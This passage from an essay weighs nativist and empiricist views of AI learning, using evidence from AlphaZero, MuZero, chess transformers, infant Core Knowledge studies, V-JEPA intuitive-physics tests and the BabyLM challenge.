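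Marcus has a better argument about convolution, which he takes from LeCun. In 1989, LeCun wrote that good generalisation on real-world problems was usually thought impossible "unless some a priori knowledge about the task is built into the system". Marcus contrasts this with LeCun's later view that none of the ten items need be innate. Buckner answers that a bias towards translational invariance is consistent with origin empiricism if it applies by default to many tasks. He adds that this bias assumes far less about space than the Euclidean geometry that Descartes and Leibniz thought innate. He suggests that LeCun was objecting in the NYU debate to biologically implausible ways of achieving the invariance, and notes that LeCun accepted local connections between units as a feature that need not be learned. This answers the charge that convolution makes LeCun a nativist in Buckner's sense,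 but Marcus is still right that LeCun's best-known success came from building something in.

### What happened when researchers removed parts

AlphaGo Zero used the symmetries of Go, the eight rotations and reflections of each position, in both training and search. AlphaZero used none of them, even for Go, and still won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. The match doesn't isolate the effect of removing the symmetries, because AlphaZero's training differed in other ways and used 21 million games of Go, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. The extra games may have made up for the missing structure, as Goyal and Bengio's remark about disguised data would suggest.

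Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, went much further with MuZero. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search relies instead on a learned model:

- s⁰ = h(o) turns the observed board, o, into an internal state.
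- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a state and a possible move, aᵏ, and predicts the immediate reward and the next state.
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) predicts the best moves and the likely result.

MuZero's model is trained only to predict moves, results and rewards, so its internal states don't have to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. It also set a record across 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041%, where 100% is the level of human testers. The previous best program scored 1,921%.

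MuZero still had a good deal of built-in structure, including tree search, convolution and an input format designed for each kind of game. The environment also provided information about who had won and which moves were legal in the actual position, but not which were legal in the positions MuZero simulated during search.

Even so, the result counts against Marcus's expectation that DeepMind would probably do worse if it removed more human knowledge. He had also predicted that a single system for board games and Atari would need a broader set of innate machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier systems, and he was partly right. MuZero had tree search, which the earlier Atari program lacked, and new machinery for learning a model, but it had less built-in knowledge of board games than AlphaZero.

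MuZero also gives Buckner some evidence that tree search is general. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, a version trained without search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. But once MuZero was trained, extra search helped much less in Atari than in Go.

Convolution has turned out to be replaceable too, at least in chess. Marcus wrote that he would be "astonished" if DeepMind could match its Go results in comparable training time without convolution "or something doing similar work". Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, built a transformer that treats the 64 squares as separate inputs, and compared three ways of telling it where each square is. They measured how often a small version predicted the preferred move:

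| Position information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A learned code for each square | 57.44% |
| A learned adjustment for each horizontal and vertical displacement | 58.23% |
| Learned vectors relating pairs of squares, which can affect attention in more ways | 59.27% |

Monroe and Chalmers found that switching from the worst method to the best added 1.83 percentage points, more than the roughly 1.5 points added by doubling the size of the network. They conclude that "domain-specific enhancements" can largely replace scale. But the best method gave the network a flexible way to relate squares, without specifying how the pieces move. Most of the network's attention units then learned to follow the moves of a bishop, knight, rook or king. This is the process Buckner describes, in which general structure becomes specialised through training.

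Their largest network, with 243 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), reached an Elo rating of 2,385 without searching beyond the next move. AlphaZero's convolutional network scored 1,853 when it chose moves in the same way. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means about a 75% chance of winning. This result doesn't strictly refute Marcus, because he was writing about Go, which suits convolution better than chess does, and about networks given the same training time. His exception for "something doing similar work" might also cover a transformer that has information about displacements.

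Removing the search is harder. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 when its network played alone. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to close the gap with a transformer of 270 million parameters. It reads the position as a string of text, predicts the value of each legal move and plays the best one. In online blitz games against people, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, although its rating against other programs was only 2,299. They also ran a tournament between programs, on a separate rating scale:

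| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero, and the version in this tournament used convolution. The figures for AlphaZero and Leela without search come from the part of the network that evaluates positions. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but AlphaZero and Leela each lost more than 400 points without search.

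The transformer also learned from search. It was trained on 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that uses search, and producing them took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. Ruoss and colleagues also added two checks during play. One detects moves that would repeat a position for the third time, and the other uses Stockfish when the transformer rates its top five moves as almost certain wins. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on 500 million games that an earlier program had played with search. Leela's later transformer BT4, which *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines, can play at grandmaster level without search, but its training also relied on search. The strongest programs still search when they play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 computer-chess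 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela.

Marcus's claim that complex board games require tree search has therefore held up better than his expectations about game knowledge. In his formula, though, the search that produced the transformer's training data counts as experience (*e*), not as an innate algorithm (*a*). A network with no innate search can learn to approximate the results of a search if another system supplies them.

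### Hand-written symbols or network structure

The symmetries and the rules used in the search, which researchers removed most easily, were specific to particular games, while tree search is a general procedure. This fits Buckner's view better than Marcus's. But Marcus can also cite tree search in support of his view, since he counts it as a classical symbolic technique and calls the AlphaGo programs "a deeply structured hybrid" close to what he had been advocating.

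In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus argued for hybrid systems that would use explicit knowledge to build and reason about internal models of the world. He illustrated the need with a simple network trained to copy binary numbers. All the training examples were even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. Given 1111, the network typically output 1110. A person sees at once that the rule is to copy every digit, but the network had separate weights for the last digit, and these had been trained only on 0s.

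A programmer could fix this by writing the rule f(x) = x, as Marcus's approach suggests. Another solution is convolution with a filter one digit wide, so that what the network learns about copying a 1 in the first position also applies in the last. The filter does what Marcus wants from an operation over variables, although nobody has written the rule by hand. In this case, the two approaches differ less than their supporters suggest. The filter works only because its designer assumed that every digit should be treated the same way, and a rule such as reversing the digits would need a different structure.

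Results from board games also may not extend to the problems that concern Marcus most. Marcus objected in 2020 that Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" came from closed domains such as games, whereas common sense is open-ended. In Go, a program can play millions of practice games and find out for certain who won each one. Few everyday problems allow anything like this, so knowledge that programs didn't need in Go might still be useful elsewhere.

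Whether a hybrid's success supports Marcus also depends on what its symbolic part does. AlphaZero's search helps to find the move. The transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations benefited from search mostly before play began, when Stockfish used it to produce those evaluations. If a language model revises a proof in response to a proof checker's error messages, the checker helps to find the proof, much as search helps AlphaZero. If the checker examines only the finished proof, the network found the proof without it, and the success is evidence that symbolic tools are useful for verification but not that networks need them to reason.

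## Whether human-like learning needs innate concepts

AlphaZero needed far more games to learn Go than anyone could play in a lifetime. Children learn from much less experience, and many nativists think children can do this only because they start with innate concepts.

### Start-up software

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argue that people learn new tasks quickly because they already have "start-up software", abilities that appear early in childhood and support later learning. These abilities include intuitive physics, such as expecting objects to persist and not pass through each other, and intuitive psychology, such as expecting agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently.

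Their main example is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and has to avoid bears and other dangers. They compare people with DQN, a DeepMind program from 2015 that learned each game from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN played Frostbite for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the professional game tester who set the human standard, and reached less than 10% of the tester's score. An improved version eventually reached 83%, but it learned slowly:

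| Hours of play | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|
| 2 | Under 3.5% (random play gives about 1.5%) |
| 116 | 19% |
| 231 | 46% |

Two of the paper's authors then watched an expert play for two minutes, and each beat the professional's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes of play. This was an informal test with two people, but most players grasp the basics of Frostbite within minutes. Lake and colleagues suggest that a player who sees an expert avoid the birds infers that birds are dangerous, without having to die to learn it. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as catching as many fish as possible or getting the lowest score, whereas DQN would need retraining.

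Game-playing programs have since become much more efficient. EfficientZero, a 2021 program based on MuZero, had a median score above the human level across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, although it still did far worse than people at Frostbite. A network therefore needs less experience than one would infer from the original numbers, but this doesn't explain why people are so flexible.

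A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because a person comes to Frostbite with years of experience and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was their point. They describe themselves as "agnostic with regards to the origins" of the start-up software, which could be innate or learned in infancy. So their argument doesn't make them nativists, even by Marcus's generous definition. Language models illustrate why the origin matters. Millière and Buckner note that older networks couldn't learn from a few examples, which once counted as evidence for Lake's view, and that large language models are good at learning this way. These models have something like start-up software, but they learned it from enormous amounts of text.

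Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues replied for DeepMind in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017). They accepted nearly all of Lake's ingredients but wanted machines to learn them with as little hand-engineering as possible. They argued that programmers can write down intuitive physics and psychology because mature sciences of both exist, but that nobody has a comparable theory of Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They also compared two programs that can draw new versions of a handwritten character after seeing it once. Lake's program had a built-in model of pen strokes, while DeepMind's needed extensive training on other characters. They answered that Lake's program also depended on training, in the form of its designers' experience. DeepMind's program could also learn about faces without modification.

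This reply is convincing about engineering, where the effort of writing knowledge by hand matters. It is less informative about children, because they have neither programmers to write knowledge for them nor training sets like DeepMind's.

### Human performance and the evidence from infants

Buckner thinks critics of deep learning often overrate people. He calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", a mixture of anthropocentrism and a confabulated view of our abilities. He cites evidence that human judgement is unreliable and that we understand introspection and common sense less well than we suppose. A critic who compares a network's mistakes with an idealised person's performance is applying a double standard. The warning is useful, but it hardly applies to the Frostbite comparison, which used real people's scores.

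He also argues that Marcus, Lake and others treat the case for Core Knowledge in infants as almost beyond dispute, though developmental psychologists still argue about it. He points to failed replications of some of the field's best-known results and suggests that nativists wait until the debate is settled.

The three failed replications he cites all concern social understanding. Kulke and colleagues (2018) and Kampis and colleagues (2020) repeated tests of whether people look in advance to where someone with a false belief will search. Salvadori and colleagues (2015) repeated an experiment in which infants had preferred a puppet that helped another to one that hindered it. In 2025, a much larger replication by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues in the ManyBabies project tested for a similar preference in 37 laboratories. Of the infants who watched one character help another and a third hinder it,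 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce.

These results are a serious problem for the view that infants are born with a preference for helpers, but they don't affect the evidence about objects, which is the part of Core Knowledge that matters most to Marcus's list. Lake and colleagues report that infants of two months, and perhaps younger, expect objects to persist, to move along continuous paths, to hold together and to be solid. Infants use these expectations to divide a scene into objects before they use colour or texture. Newborn chicks provide further evidence, because researchers can control their experience from hatching. In 2013, Justin Wood found that chicks could recognise an object from new angles at the start of their experience with objects.

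But even a two-month-old has been awake for hundreds of hours. Other expectations come later. Infants distinguish liquids from solids at around six months, and have expectations about inertia, support and collisions by their first birthday. Either learning or the gradual maturing of innate systems could produce that sequence.

Some nativists posit more innate structure than Core Knowledge does. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, praise Spelke's evidence but find her six innate systems "too confining". They rely on the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that if people come to know more than their experience could have taught them, something innate must supply the rest. Buckner cites an opposing argument by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who thinks genes probably specify general patterns of wiring rather than knowledge of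 particular subjects. Neither argument can settle the matter without an estimate of how much a general learner could learn from a child's experience.

### No amount of data, or not enough

The poverty of the stimulus is best known from linguistics. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A child might guess that the rule is to move the first "is", which works for simpler sentences such as "The man is happy". Chomsky argued that children hear too few sentences that distinguish the two rules, and that they choose correctly because innate grammatical principles exclude the wrong one.

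Millière and Buckner distinguish two claims about language learning that people often confuse. The strong claim is that a learner without innate grammar could not learn a language from any amount of exposure. Fewer linguists believe this than used to, but it still appears in a popular 2021 textbook. The developmental claim is that the language a child actually hears isn't enough to learn from without innate grammar.

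Large language models are good evidence against the strong claim, because they produce grammatical sentences without built-in rules of grammar. But developers train them on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps a hundred million at most, so their success does not settle the developmental claim. The comparison is unfair to the models in some ways, because a child can see what people are talking about, act on it and get a reply, while a model trained only on text has none of this help.

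In *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, Long (2024) notes that arguments that AI must have innate domain-specific structure often borrow the poverty of the stimulus argument from the debate about humans. He argues that it doesn't carry over to machines, because engineers can give a machine far more data than a child gets. Long thinks nativism is clearly not the only possible route to human-level AI, but he treats whether it is the most practical route as a separate question. He sees a trade-off between building machinery directly and letting a system learn or evolve it, but thinks evidence from the past decade favours learning from large amounts of data.

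Long's argument works against the claim that machines need innate concepts to reach human-level ability. It doesn't address whether they need them to learn as efficiently as a child. Experiments that limit the data are the relevant ones for that question.

### Learning physics from video

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could learn about objects without built-in knowledge of them. LeCun, Marcus's opponent in the NYU debate, co-wrote the paper. The network, V-JEPA, learns by predicting abstract features of hidden parts of a video instead of every pixel, and it learns which features to use.

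To test it, they borrowed the method of the infant experiments. They showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one of them physically impossible, and measured its "surprise" at each:

surprise = ‖p(f(past)) − f′(future)‖₁

Here f turns the frames so far into features, p predicts the features of the next frames, and f′, a slowly updated copy of f, computes their actual features. The answer is correct if the impossible video produces more surprise. V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on the IntPhys test, and 66% and 62% on two others, where guessing gives 50%. Networks that predicted pixels, and language models that could process video, did little better than untrained networks.

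A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video scored above 70% on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system doesn't need hardwired core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. This helps Buckner, since predicting hidden features is a general-purpose method. However, they kept total training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so this version went through its 128 hours about 2,000 times. The videos were online tutorials, which differ a good deal from what an infant sees. V-JEPA also did no better than untrained networks on solidity, one of the principles that two-month-olds seem to expect objects to follow.

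A harder test makes the result look less impressive. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used IntPhys 2, which has more realistic lighting, obstacles and camera movement. They trained a V-JEPA network on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between 6 and 32 months old, and compared it with other networks:

| Network | Training video | Accuracy |
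|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | Children's head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA, Garrido's 128-hour version | Online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |

People scored 96%. This gap is hard to attribute to anthropofabulation, although people made mistakes on the original IntPhys, where V-JEPA matched or beat them.

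Marcus could cite these failures as evidence that the networks lack something. But they don't show that a child's experience is too poor, because the network trained on thousands of times more video failed too. Su and colleagues suspect that the networks fail because they can't act, whereas children can compare what they do with what they see. An empiricist could accept that explanation.

Lake has also worked on the empiricist side of this question. With Emin Orhan and others, he trained generic networks on SAYCam, and Su and colleagues report that these networks learned meaningful representations of visual objects. The VideoMAE network in the table comes from that work, which suggests that what a child sees contains enough information for a general learner to recognise many objects, even if the same network can't tell possible events from impossible ones.

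In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), Aw, Kotar and colleagues got much better results from children's video by building in more structure. Their network sees all of one frame and 10% of another from less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. It has to get what things look like from the first frame and how they move from the visible patches of the second. When Aw and colleagues hid equal parts of both frames instead, the network did much worse.

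Hand-written procedures then extract information from the trained network. To find an object, a procedure shifts a small patch of the image and compares the network's predictions with and without the shift. Whatever moves with the patch counts as part of the same object.

After training on 868 hours of video from 34 children, the system identified the farther of two points more than 90% of the time. It scored close to 100% on most parts of a test of simple physical interactions, such as a hand pushing an object. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child, about 13 days of waking life, did about as well on most tasks. Versions shown the child's clips only once, roughly in order of age, did too.

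The physics test was easier than IntPhys 2. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was, and the test left out object permanence, the subject of Baillargeon's experiment with the screen. The children were also at least five months old. They could reach for things and choose where to look, so their videos don't show what a two-month-old could have learned.

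Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism", meaning that the design, the learning method and the procedures are innate and the network learns everything else from experience. They present this as a challenge to strong nativism, and it shows that a system can learn a great deal about objects without a stored concept of an object. But the procedure for finding objects assumes that the parts of an object move together, which is very close to Spelke's principle that objects hold together. The procedure is also useful for little else. By Buckner's own test, it therefore looks domain-specific, which would make the system slightly nativist. Aw and colleagues leave open whether a child could learn such procedures, and which side their system supports depends on the answer.

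### Learning grammar from fewer words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests the developmental claim about language more directly. Researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Most of the grammar tests use pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Millière and Buckner report that the first winners scored higher on a standard test of this kind than models trained on trillions of words. They take this as tentative evidence that networks can learn grammar from less data than nativists supposed.

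Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, are more sceptical, though they take no side on innate grammar. They find that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of data generally remain below human level. The training is also less childlike than the word limits suggest. Only about 10% of the second winner's data came from transcripts of conversations with children, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used none. Models usually go through their data several times, and the current rules allow ten passes, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of the earlier rounds replied that people can return to remembered sentences and learn from them again. Bazin and colleagues object that this assumes a lot about how children acquire syntax, and that the organisers gave no evidence for it.

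Making the training more childlike hasn't helped much so far. Bazin and colleagues report that presenting simple sentences before complicated ones brings no consistent improvement. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for the 2026 round, reports that in the previous round no entry that learned through interaction beat the best text-only models, and no entry that used images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. These results are awkward for empiricists who expect sight and conversation to make up for the shortage of words, although the models had only a crude substitute for a child's social interactions.

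In an experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, Yedetore and colleagues (2023) tested Chomsky's example. They trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words from transcripts of conversations with children, then examined how the networks formed questions. The networks predicted ordinary sentences well, but their questions fitted the wrong rule based on word order better than the right rule based on clauses. This is some of the best evidence for the developmental claim, at least for networks that learn from text alone. It shows that these networks needed a different bias or richer input, but not that the missing bias must be specific to language.

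Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) found a way to supply such a bias without writing rules into the network. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, they used a Bayesian model that favours certain kinds of grammatical pattern to generate many artificial languages. They then trained a network on these languages until its starting weights let it learn a new one from a few examples. The resulting network learned artificial languages from about as little data as the Bayesian model needed, and did slightly better than an ordinary network when trained on English from conversations with children.

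This method puts the bias in the network's weights, so it fits neither side of Buckner's contrast between hand-written symbols and network structure. Evolution might have given children a similar head start. But the network acquired its bias from artificial languages alone. If that bias turned out to be useful only for language, a child born with it would fit Buckner's definition of nativism, even without any explicit grammatical rules.
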